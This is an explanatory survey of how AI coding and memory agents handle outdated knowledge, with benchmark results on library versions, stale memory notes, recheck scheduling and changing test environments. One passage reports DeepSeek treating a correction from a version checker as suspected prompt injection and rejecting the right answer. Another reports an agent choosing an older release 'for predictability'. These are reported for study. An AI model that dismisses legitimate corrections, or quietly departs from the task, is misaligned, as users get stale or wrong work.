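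An error about an unknown parameter could mean a typo, but if the call matches what the agent remembers, the library has more likely changed. The agent should then doubt the other things it remembers about that library too. One such error is often enough evidence of a change, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from repeated failures.

### One parameter and four options

In one GitChameleon 2.0 problem, the model has to draw a violin plot with seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, and adjust the plot's bandwidth. A violin plot shows the distribution of data as a smooth outline, and the bandwidth controls how smooth that outline is. GPT-4o mini used the old parameter `bw`, but the prompt specified seaborn 0.13.0, which had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

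Suppose a coding agent gets a similar task in a project that pins seaborn 0.13.0. The user wants an outline 1.5 times as smooth as usual, and the agent remembers only the `bw` parameter.

| What the agent does | What it learns | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts its memory | Nothing | That the parameter has changed |
| Reads the version file | The project uses 0.13.0 | Whether `bw` changed by that version |
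| Reads the 0.13.0 documentation | Two parameters replace `bw`, and what each does | Whether its code works in this project |
| Runs the code | `bw` still works but triggers a warning | Which replacement the user needs |

Running the code is a less reliable test here than it was for `scipy.histogram`. Seaborn 0.13.0 still accepts `bw`, treats it as `bw_method` and prints a warning that `bw` will stop working in a later version. An agent that checks only whether a chart appeared will think the code is fine. The benchmark catches the mistake because its test checks for the old parameter.

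Only the documentation shows which replacement to use. `bw_adjust` multiplies the usual bandwidth, while `bw_method` can set it directly, as a multiple of the data's standard deviation. For 100 data points, the usual multiple is

100^(−1/5) ≈ 0.4

so the user wants about 0.6. If the agent follows the warning and simply renames `bw` to `bw_method`, keeping the value of 1.5, the code runs without any complaint and draws an outline two and a half times too smooth.

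A single file may contain hundreds of calls, so an agent can't read the documentation for every one. But it needs to read the version file only once, and one run of the tests covers many calls. It can then look up the documentation only for calls that produce a warning or that belong to a library whose pinned version is newer than most of the code the agent learned from.

### Which versions current agents choose

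Coding agents also decide which libraries, and which versions of them, to add to a project. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in autumn 2026. They gave the agents 60 tasks across six systems for distributing software, ran each task three times, and never mentioned a library in the request. When the agents added the expected library, Opus chose something other than the latest release in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%.

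Most of the Opus failures involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code. Both agents chose an outdated component for it in all 30 runs, such as version 4 of a common component when version 7 was current. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version of a library from npm or PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python.

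The difference comes mostly from the tools. Agents usually add an npm or PyPI library with a command that fetches the latest release by default. GitHub Actions has no such command, so they type the version from memory without checking it. The good results with libraries therefore show that the agents had learned to use these commands, not that they knew their knowledge was out of date.

Looking up the version did not always help either. DeepSeek twice consulted an index for Java libraries that was out of date. In another run, it found the newest release of a database library, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

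Sharma and colleagues built a program, YUL, that checks each version in the manifest against the official registry before the agent can save the file. If a version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the latest one. With YUL running, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated version, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54. Without such a check, an agent can ignore a prompt asking for recent versions.

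DeepSeek sometimes distrusted the correction. In 11 runs it suspected prompt injection, and in one it insisted that "v7 doesn't exist". Some readers had suggested that training against such attacks could explain Gemini's disbelief, and DeepSeek itself gave a suspected attack as its reason. The suspicion had some basis, because DeepSeek's software showed YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool, without saying who had written it. Claude's software labels such messages and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus never objected. Since both the model and the software differed, the experiment can't show which of them explains the different reactions.

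In some runs, DeepSeek compared the suggested releases with the official list on GitHub and then accepted them. This is a good way to handle a surprising correction because it protects the agent from both forged messages and its own outdated memory.

### Outdated code that still runs

Cipollone and colleagues found that when a model didn't know the right function, it rarely named one from the wrong version. It usually used a familiar function that exists in most versions, or invented one. An invented function fails at once, but a familiar one often runs without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to look anything up.

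The benchmark counts any function other than the original programmer's as wrong, so some of these substitutions are harmless. Others give a wrong result, as with the violin plot, and only a test that checks the result will reveal them.

Security problems are even easier to miss, since a vulnerable library normally works and passes ordinary tests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to the libraries used in popular projects on GitHub. When agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than human programmers did. To catch this, an agent has to think to compare the version with a list of known vulnerabilities, which takes little effort.

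### When the old version is the right one

An agent should not always update a project's libraries. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 files that list the libraries used in public Python projects, and found that many of the pinned versions were well behind the latest release. Updating one library can break others that rely on it, so teams often delay updates deliberately.

The agents sometimes chose an old version for a good reason. One task in Sharma and colleagues' study required code that runs on Java 7, which current releases of the Kotlin programming language no longer support. Both agents usually picked an older Kotlin release. DeepSeek made sensible use of error messages to find one, trying successively older releases until the project built. The study counts all these choices as stale, so its figures of 29% and 39% include some correct decisions. An agent that always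 used the latest release would also cause problems in projects that need an old one.

Tests that reward only up-to-date code can't detect an agent that updates too eagerly. The benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) avoids this problem by running its tasks under both an older and a newer version of each library.

A project's owners should decide which version of a dependency to use, and the agent can look up how to write code for that version. In a new project with no special requirements, the latest stable release is a reasonable default. In an existing project, the agent should write for the pinned version and report any known vulnerability in it instead of quietly updating. A manifest rarely records why somebody pinned a version, so the agent often can't tell whether the reason still applies.

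## Saved notes that are no longer true

A pinned version number is a kind of note that people leave for whoever works on the project next. Agents that work for weeks also write their own notes, because a model keeps what it learns from one day to the next only if it or the software around it saves the information. Developers therefore give long-running agents a memory, usually a store of short texts about users, tools and earlier tasks. When a new task starts, the software searches the store and puts the notes that seem relevant into the context.

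A saved note does not update when the world changes. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a team's travel itinerary before a pause. During the pause, the team switches to another hotel, the railway changes the departure time, and nobody arranges the pickup. When the agent returns, the itinerary is still relevant and accurately records the earlier plan. If the agent uses it to book the pickup, the car will go to the wrong place at the wrong time, and the agent will get no error message before the car arrives.

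Outdated notes can do more harm than having no memory. In one *TEPA* (2026) experiment where the facts had completely reversed, an agent that never withdrew its old notes did worse than an agent with no notes.

### Old and new notes side by side

An agent that has recorded a change may still retrieve the outdated note. Suppose its memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Most memory systems search by similarity of meaning, and both notes are about equally similar to the question "Which team does Peter Sagan ride for now?" *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated note first for 53% of the questions.

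Sorting the top two results by date put the current note first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46%. But the old note was still in the context, and one of the two language models answering from these results did worse than it had without the sorting. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first note for every question, but one had overwritten old versions and the other had kept them. When the notes showed no dates, the old versions lowered one model's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and the other model's by 65.6.

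Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two notes are about the same thing. A system that matched exact names put the current note first 97% of the time when every note used the full name. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17%.

### A cyclist with a broken leg

The two notes about Sagan contradict each other directly, but people rarely update an assistant so explicitly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without mentioning it. In the paper's main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, they say they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. The injury should change any advice about getting to work.

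In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, which includes the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life undermines a belief about another. Language models wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed and edited them. The two relevant conversations are hidden among 48 unrelated ones, totaling about 150,000 tokens.

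Each scenario comes with three questions, making 1,200 in all:

- *Noticing the change.* Does the user still cycle to work? The model passes if it recognises that this may no longer be true.
- *Rejecting an outdated premise.* Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan? The model has to question the premise or bring up the injury.
- *Acting on the change unprompted.* Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? The model has to avoid recommending the bike, although the question mentions neither cycling nor the leg.

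The table shows the results for each test, averaged over both halves of the benchmark. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository. The last two rows show GPT-4o mini with two memory systems.

| System | Notices the change | Rejects the premise | Acts unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
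| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without a memory system, at 55.2%. These models had both remarks in their context, so a failed search can't explain their errors. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and the differences between the tests are probably more informative now than the scores.

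Models did worst when the user asked as if the old state still held. Going along with the question is partly reasonable, because a user's question is evidence about the world, as it was when people asked chatbots about Maduro. Someone who asks for a cycling plan may have recovered. Some of the failures would also do little harm, since a person with a broken leg can still own a bike that needs maintenance. But a model could pass the test without refusing, by mentioning the injury and asking whether the leg has healed, and the models almost never did so.

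The third test is closest to ordinary use, but its scores are probably a little too low. A language model graded the answers. People checked 80 of its verdicts on this test and found that it had failed 7 of the 42 answers they considered correct and passed none they considered incorrect.

### Having the new fact and not using it

Chao and colleagues examined the failures of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. For questions with an outdated premise, its search found the new information 77.5% of the time, but it still failed 99% of those cases. In one scenario, it answered correctly that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When next asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it started listing them. Its search for that question ranked the old note about Seattle first and the best note about Austin tenth.

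The problem started when LightMem saved the new information. It retrieved the old note for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. So both notes stayed in the store with equal status, and the wording of each later question largely determined which one the model used.

Agents that use tools have a similar problem. On the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent had the correct latest value in its context in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30.

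*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) found that the usual way of checking an answer before sending it, which is to compare each statement in the draft with the evidence, misses most of these errors. In the paper's tests, such checkers caught between 44% and 100% of outdated assumptions when the draft or the question stated them, but only 6% to 38% in answers to open-ended requests. A weekend plan can depend on the user living in Seattle without saying so, just as the Normandy itinerary depended on the museum being open.

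Sun and He therefore also check in the other direction. Their system lists what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft fits each change. It scored 73.6% on the full STALE benchmark, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of the gain came from the method rather than the extra computation.

### Revising old notes when new information arrives

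Chao and colleagues' own remedy, CUPMEM, does most of its processing when it saves notes at the end of a conversation. It extracts anything that suggests a change in the user's situation, then looks for older notes that the change could affect, including notes on other subjects. An injury, for example, leads it to review notes about transport. A language model decides whether to keep each old note, replace it, or mark it as stale. If the old note is unsafe to rely on but the new state is unclear, CUPMEM records that the current state is unknown. When the user later asks a question, the model is allowed to treat only the active notes as current.

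This raised GPT-4o mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all its advantage over Gemini came from rejecting outdated premises. CUPMEM scored only 37.5% on acting unprompted, compared with Gemini's 63%. Rejecting a false premise helps when the question contains one, but a request for a commute plan has none, so the model still has to work out that the leg matters.

The people who built CUPMEM also built the benchmark, but Xiong and colleagues have since tested CUPMEM independently. On 60 episodes based on the harder kind of scenario, with a Qwen model in place of GPT-4o mini, it scored 80.6% overall and 75% on acting unprompted. The set-ups differ, but the 75% suggests that a weak base model was partly responsible for the original 37.5%. But CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the simpler memory systems in the comparison, which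 scored between 30% and 33%. It also relies on a fixed list of the areas of life that a note can be about, which may not fit a user's situation.

### Notes that nobody corrects

In every STALE scenario, the user eventually says something that reveals the change. But a supplier may close its local warehouse without telling anyone, and then the agent can find out only by checking.

*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a limited number of actions between the agent's task and rechecking its notes. Each note depends on one or more facts that the agent could check, such as whether a path is open or what a shop charges. To decide whether to use an action on a recheck, the agent needs to know how likely each note is to be out of date.

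Suppose that a fact changes from what the note records at a rate of λ per step, and changes back at a rate of μ. If q is the chance that the note is stale, then over a short time dt this chance rises by λ(1 − q)dt, because some true notes become stale, and falls by μq·dt, because some stale notes become true again. The two cancel out when q equals λ/(λ + μ). Solving for the time in between gives

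q(t + d) = q* + (q(t) − q*)e^(−kd)

Here q(t) is the chance that the note is stale at step t, and d is the number of steps since step t without new information about it. The total rate of change is k = λ + μ. If the agent hasn't checked a note for a very long time, the chance that it is stale is q* = λ/k. The larger k is, the faster q approaches q*. If the fact never changes back, μ is zero and q* is 1, which gives the simple decay formula for stored knowledge.

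A fact that has changed may change back, as when a closed path reopens, so ERRAND stops using a stale note but keeps it, along with earlier values. Few memory systems allow for this. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven existing systems, and questions about states that had reverted were the hardest group, with 47.3% accuracy.

### When a check pays

Take a fact that changes at a rate of 0.02 per step and changes back at a rate of 0.01. Then k = 0.03 and q* = 2/3. If the agent has just checked the note and found it true, q starts at 0, and after 20 steps

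q = 2/3 × (1 − e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.30

Suppose that acting on a stale note wastes 10 steps and checking it takes 2. At a 30% probability that the note is stale, using it unchecked wastes an average of 0.30 × 10 = 3 steps, so checking is worthwhile. Checking becomes worthwhile once this probability, q, passes 20%, about 12 steps after the last check.

The agent can also ignore the note and do the task some other way. If a true note saves 5 steps, ignoring it has an expected cost of 5(1 − q). A check saves the agent from having to choose between these two risks, so for a single use it is worth the smaller of them:

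value of a check = min{10q, 5(1 − q)}

| Steps since last check | Chance the note is stale | Cost of using it | Cost of ignoring it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 0.9 | 4.5 | Use it |
| 20 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.5 | Check |
| 50 | 52% | 5.2 | 2.4 | Check |
| 100 | 63% | 6.3 | 1.8 | Ignore it |

Checking is therefore worthwhile only from about step 12 to step 77. Before step 12 the note is probably still true, and after step 77 it is so doubtful that the agent does better to work without it than to spend 2 steps checking. If the agent expects to use the answer twice before it goes out of date again, the check is worth twice as much and would be worthwhile even at step 100.

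ERRAND makes this calculation for every note the agent retrieves. It multiplies the value of a check by how often the agent uses the note and by how long the answer should remain useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. It compares the result with a minimum, which rises when the budget for checks is running out and falls when plenty is left. If no check meets the minimum, the agent continues its task. These steps are simple arithmetic and need no calls to a language model.

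### What the rechecks achieved

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND in a simulated world of places, paths and objects. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, started with 26 true notes and spent 2,000 steps carrying out orders to go somewhere or deliver something, while paths closed and requirements changed without notice. An agent that never checked its notes succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, but on only 6.3% of those that relied on an outdated one.

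The researchers compared several ways of using at most 12 of every 100 actions for checks. The first two columns show the success rate on all steps where the notes mattered. The first column is for the usual mix of orders, and the second is for a mix with more orders to places the agent seldom passed. The last column shows the share of note uses in which the note was stale, with the usual mix.

| Policy | Usual orders | More out-of-the-way orders | Stale uses |
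|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 45.4% | 43.2% |
| No checks, but stale notes hidden | 53.8% | 47.3% | 3.4% |
| Random checks | 60.8% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 56.5% | 17.1% |
| Most doubtful note first, whenever allowed | 61.9% | 57.2% | 21.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 67.1% | 12.2% |

The second policy could see the simulation's record of which notes were stale, which no real agent could have. It almost never used a stale note, but it barely beat doing nothing, because hiding a note about a closed path doesn't tell the agent which path is open. A check shows the agent that the old fact is wrong and also gives it the new one.

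More checking didn't make up for poor choices about what to check. With no limit on checks, the policy that checked the most doubtful note used 70.7% of its steps on checks and succeeded 67.4% of the time. ERRAND, also with no limit, used only 11% of its steps on checks and succeeded 71.4% of the time.

These results are good but narrower than the table suggests. On the occasions when the agent used a note, ERRAND led the most-doubtful-first policy by only 1.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. With a model half the size, its lead on the main measure shrank from 10 points to 2.1. The researchers had set a target in advance of beating that policy on both success measures and on spending at two of three budget levels, but they met it at only one. Nobody has tried the method with a large current model. The gain was bigger with the larger of the two models tested, but two small models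 are not enough to show a trend.

### Notes off the usual path

An agent checks some of its notes in the course of its normal work. If it walks along a path every day, it finds out within a day when the path closes. In the worked example, a note that the agent confirms in passing every 5 steps never has more than a 9% chance of being stale, while a note it hasn't come across for 100 steps has a 63% chance, though both look the same in the store. The notes the agent uses most often keep turning out to be right, which may mislead it into trusting the whole collection.

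Agents also tend to need their rarely used notes at bad moments. A repair shop's agent orders from its main supplier every week, so it soon hears of any delay. It needs its note about the backup supplier only when the main one has failed, and by then a mistake does more harm and there is less time to correct it.

When the agent in the experiment made no checks, sending it to out-of-the-way places more often raised the share of stale uses from 43.2% to 54.8%. The policy of checking the most doubtful note used slightly more of its budget where the agent's notes covered the task well than where they covered it badly. ERRAND did the opposite, and its lead grew from 2.3 points on the best-covered steps to 12.9 on the worst-covered ones.

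Wu and colleagues follow one note, that a bomb needed a short fuse, through two runs. At step 641 the requirement changed to a long fuse. The agent that checks its most doubtful notes first had checked this one at step 503, when it was still true. It didn't check the note again, and at step 720 it delivered a bomb with the wrong fuse. With the rates the researchers set for this kind of fact (0.002 and 0.0025 per step), the formula gives a 28% chance that the note was out of date by step 720.

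ERRAND never set out to check the fuse either. At step 690 it went to the same watchtower to check a different note, saw the new requirement, and made a successful delivery at step 722. The researchers chose this case for the contrast, and luck clearly played a part. But it illustrates the low-effort habit of comparing every observation with the notes, including notes about things the agent didn't come to check.

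### What the method has to assume

The formula depends on accurate rates, which a real agent isn't given. In the main experiment, ERRAND's values for λ and μ appear to come from the same schedule that made the simulated world change. A second experiment, with simulated software tools, was a fairer test because it varied the speed of change tenfold without giving ERRAND this information. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%, at most 3 points below a version given the true rates. A policy that scheduled its checks using published estimates of how long facts last succeeded 68.3% of the time when change was slow, but only 46.7% when it was fast. When change was fast, it did worse than the most-doubtful-first policy, which uses no schedule.

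An agent could estimate the rates from its own checks. If it has rechecked 40 supplier notes, each a month after the last check, and found that 4 had changed, the rate is about 10% a month. But with only four changes, the true rate could easily be half or double that. In the worked example, halving λ would move the first worthwhile check from step 12 to about step 26, and doubling it would move it to step 6. An error of that size wastes some effort, but the method still works. A rate that suddenly jumps is more dangerous, because an agent that rarely checks a note will be slow to discover that it should check more often.

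An agent also has to update its belief about each note correctly when it sees new evidence. When the researchers made ERRAND treat confirmations and contradictions alike, its success rate fell by 13 points, more than with any other change they tried. The rate fell by 5 points when they made ERRAND assume that facts never change back.

Other assumptions fit the simulation better than most real work. In the simulation, nearly every note depended on a single fact with two possible states, and a visit showed which was true. In real work, a supplier's delivery time can take many values, and its website may itself be out of date. The only way to check a note about a person, such as the cyclist's injury, may be to ask, which uses up somebody's patience rather than a number of steps.

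The agent in the experiment was also given its notes, each with the fact it rested on, the place to check it and the effort needed to get there. Wu and colleagues have not tested notes that an agent writes for itself. If such a note reads only "supplier delivers in two days", with no date or source, the agent has neither a value for d nor a place to check.

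## Test environments whose rules change without notice

The agent in the ERRAND experiment started with a full set of true notes. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace has none, so it has to learn the rules by trying things and then notice when something it learned stops being true. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities.

### Learning a hidden rule, then losing it

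In one of the benchmark's 256 episodes, the agent plays a production planner. For each work order, it picks one of four actions of increasing strength: leave the schedule alone, reorder the jobs on the same line, authorise overtime, or move the order to other equipment. It sees eight measurements per order, such as the hours of labour left and whether the line is speeding up or slowing down. Only three affect which action is best, and the agent has to find out which three and how each one affects it. Other episodes are set in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

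A hidden rule turns the three measurements into a score from −1 to 1, and the agent should take a stronger action when the score is higher. The rule may add the measurements up, use only the weakest or only the strongest, or use the first decisive one in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities but not which one applies.

An episode has 12 batches of eight orders. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test orders, or probes, and see how many points each action would earn on them. Probes don't reduce its score. The agent then chooses actions for the real orders and sees how many points it earned. Afterwards, the software deletes the real orders and the agent's choices from the context and leaves only the points, so the agent has to learn the details of the rule from its own probes.

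The rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. A new measurement replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. This changes the best action for about half of the orders. Nobody tells the agent when the rule changes, but the prompt includes a warning that it may change and that a marked fall in points could be a sign of it.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly right actions. Let p be the points an action earns, rescaled so that the worst action for that order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Let b be what a random choice would earn on the same scale. Averaging both over all orders gives

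calibrated accuracy = (p̄ − b̄) / (1 − b̄)

so random choices score 0 on average and perfect ones score 100%.

To test whether the agent noticed the change, the researchers ask it which measurements matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They compare the difference between its answers with the actual change, in which one measurement stopped mattering, another began to matter and a third reversed direction. The agent loses marks for missing changes and for reporting changes that didn't happen.

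| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Accuracy if the rule never changes | Orders probed | Change recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not tested | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 13 | 10.3% |
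| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 5 | 6.3% |

The weakest models lost little accuracy when the rule changed because they had hardly learned the old one. The six models that had learned it fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

When Wang and colleagues made seven of the models probe before every batch, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9. Leaving the old orders in the context raised average accuracy by 10.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but choose uninformative probes, although they did not measure the quality of the probes directly. Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse with the old orders in context. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 and almost never repeated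 an earlier one, so it was probably relying on evidence from before the change.

### The reversal that GPT-6 Sol missed

In 36% of episodes, the agent gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change. When agents noticed something, it was usually the replaced measurement. They correctly identified 33.5% of the measurements that were removed from or added to the rule, but only 10.8% of the reversals. Reversals are harder to score on because the agent must get the direction right both before and after the change.

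GPT-6 Sol's work on the production episode shows how an agent can collect the right evidence and still miss a reversal. At first, stronger action was needed when a line was slowing down, but after the change it was needed when a line was speeding up. GPT-6 Sol probed two orders that were identical except that one line was slowing slightly and the other was speeding up slightly. Reordering the jobs was the best action for both, so an agent that compared only the best actions would have seen no difference. But overtime, the next stronger action, earned −0.08 points for the slowing line and 0.12 for the other, which showed that the effect had reversed.

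In the next batch, GPT-6 Sol made the worst available choice by moving an order from a rapidly slowing line to other equipment. At the end of the episode, it correctly named the new measurement but still gave the old direction for line speed.

### Revising only what changed

A working agent holds many separate beliefs, and most changes affect only a few of them. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated applications, including cinema booking, rail ticketing and clinical-trial records. In each application, the agent did 16 to 32 tasks and could save notes between them. The researchers made 26 unannounced changes in total. Many operations used up a limited budget, so the agent couldn't rediscover everything for each task.

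Keeping notes helped the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 81.1 out of 100 with them and 25.9 when the researchers erased them after every task. On the first task affected by a change, it scored 50.4 with its notes. However, *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that memory methods designed for unchanging settings often reduced an agent's tool use but made it complete fewer tasks once the tools changed.

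Huang and colleagues checked whether agents revised the right notes by examining 487 cases in which an agent had correct notes on both a fact that was about to change and a related fact that wasn't. After the first affected task, the notes were correct for 21% of the changed facts and 89% of the unchanged ones. After the fourth, they were correct for 65% and 91%. So agents seldom damaged correct notes, and their main weakness was failing to update outdated ones.

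Much of that delay occurred because the agents had not yet seen the new facts. In a simulated file system, the researchers tracked 122 outdated entries across the 20 models. After the first affected task, agents had looked up the new value for only 21 of them. They eventually looked up 118, and for 104 of those, the notes were correct by the end of the task in which the agent first saw the new value.

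By the fourth task, agents had lost 14 of the file-system corrections. Qwen3.8-Max wrote down new folder identifiers but left them out of its notes two tasks later. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recorded new identifiers in one file without removing the old ones from another.

GPT-5.5 made one correction very well. Its saved recipe for delivering a file had six settings, and one of them, the destination folder, had changed without notice. The delivery failed with an error message that gave the delivery policy as the cause. GPT-5.5 saved a warning that the recipe might be out of date, and two tasks later it looked up both the policy and the folder. The policy had not changed, so taking the error message literally would have meant rewriting a part of the recipe that was still right. GPT-5.5 replaced only the folder and then made five more deliveries without looking anything up.

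A warning about one fact can also lead an agent to recheck others unnecessarily. In the clinical-trial environment, GPT-5.4 had correct notes for four corrections, plus an old warning that one of the four records had been inactive. It looked up three records instead of one, which left enough budget for only one correction. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro had the same warning, looked up only that record and made all four corrections.

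### When the old rule still applies somewhere

Replacing an outdated note is sometimes a mistake. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, point out that a rule from before an update may still hold for an older release or another organisation, and may come back if somebody undoes the update. Their memory system, EvoMem, therefore keeps the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence for every revision.

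The test used 89 command-line jobs, each in four or five successive versions. In one job, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the folder, the permissions and the deployment method change between versions. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the versions, but it solved every version of only 31.8% of the jobs. EvoMem raised these figures to 65.1% and 45.5%. Across eight models, EvoMem raised the average share of versions solved from 43.6% to 46.0%, and the average share of jobs solved in every version from 21.5% to 27.6%.

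The low scores on whole jobs don't prove that the changes made the jobs hard. If GPT-5.5 had a 62.8% chance of solving each of five unrelated tasks, it would solve all five only about 10% of the time. Each version also came with its own instructions, so the agent didn't have to notice the change. The gain from EvoMem is better evidence that the changes mattered, since it was larger for whole jobs than for single tasks. In a separate test on software projects, EvoMem also reduced how often three models' edits broke working code, from 9.1% to 6.3%.

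### Telling a change from bad luck

For an agent that learns from its own actions, the first sign of a change is often a failed action. But actions sometimes fail for temporary reasons, so the agent needs a way to decide how many failures indicate a lasting change. The cumulative-sum test is a standard statistical method for this.

Suppose an action used to succeed 95% of the time, and the agent wants to detect a drop to 50%. It keeps a running score. After each attempt, it adds the logarithm of how many times likelier the result is at the new success rate than at the old one:

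failure: ln(0.50 / 0.05) ≈ +2.30

success: ln(0.50 / 0.95) ≈ −0.64

The agent never lets the score fall below zero. Otherwise a long run of successes would build up a large negative score, and the agent would be slow to react when failures began. With the threshold set at 4, two failures in a row raise the score to 4.60 and trigger the alarm, but two failures with one success between them raise it only to 3.96.

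Lowering the alarm level makes detection faster but causes more false alarms. The table gives the averages when the score starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Failures in a row that trigger it | Attempts between false alarms | Attempts needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | about 340 | about 5 |
| 6 | 3 | about 2,150 | about 7 |

For an agent that performs the action ten times a day, level 2 produces a false alarm every two days, level 4 about one a month, and level 6 about one every seven months. Going from level 2 to level 4 delays the alarm by three attempts after a real change but prevents most of the false alarms. The best level also depends on what the alarm does. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the agent reread a web page, but a lot if it makes the agent throw away its notes.

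Smaller changes take longer to detect. At level 4, a drop to 80% takes about 22 attempts. The signal is also weaker if the agent was never very good at the task. If it succeeded 70% of the time before the change and 50% afterwards, each failure adds only ln(0.50 / 0.30) ≈ 0.51. This may partly explain why models in AdaExploreBench had trouble noticing the change. An agent that knew the old rule perfectly would have seen about half of the next eight orders go wrong, but even Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the best action only 69% of the time over a whole episode.

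### Changes that cause no failure

The test can't detect a change in the result of an action that the agent has stopped taking. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) shows this with Frozen Lake, a simple game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The first change to the map made moving down dangerous, and the agent learned to avoid it. The second change made moving down safe again. An agent that always kept the latest result of each move didn't discover this, because it never tried moving down in 381 moves. It failed all 20 of its attempts at the game, but none of those failures contradicted its outdated note that moving down was dangerous.

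A close variant of the cumulative-sum test, which cleared the memory when it detected a change, did no better. It won 14 of 20 games after the first change and none after the second.

An agent can also miss a change that makes another option better. If a supplier it rejected last year has become the cheapest, the agent may see no sign of this, because orders from its current supplier will keep arriving on time. Some failures also look like successes, as when outdated code runs but draws the wrong chart.

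### Checking memories against the environment

GLOVE adds to an agent's existing memory by recording each action, the situation, and the result. When the same action in the same situation repeatedly gives a result that was rare or absent in the records, GLOVE repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new results. It can also retest a suspect record about an action that the agent now avoids, which is how it overcame the problem in Frozen Lake.

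The agent with GLOVE won 16 of 20 games after the first map change and 15 of 20 after the second. Retesting takes extra moves, so Yin and Du also gave every method 310 moves in total after the first change. GLOVE used 30 of them for retesting and won 31 games. The next best method, which deleted its memories at regular intervals, won 18.

They also tried GLOVE in a simulated online shop where clicking "Buy Now" led to a page of decoy buttons, and the right button changed twice. An agent using GPT-4o and ordinary memory succeeded 85% of the time at first and 0% after each change. With GLOVE, it succeeded 85% of the time at first, 85% after the first change and 95% after the second. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, but the difference is far too big to be luck.

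GLOVE also tracks rewards, so it can detect some rule changes that leave the visible result the same. In another version of Frozen Lake, the two goals swapped values, so an agent could still reach its usual goal but earned half as much. GLOVE raised the agent's score from 50 to 97.5. If a change affects neither the visible results nor the feedback, no method that relies on experience can detect it.

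### Beliefs that have to pass a test

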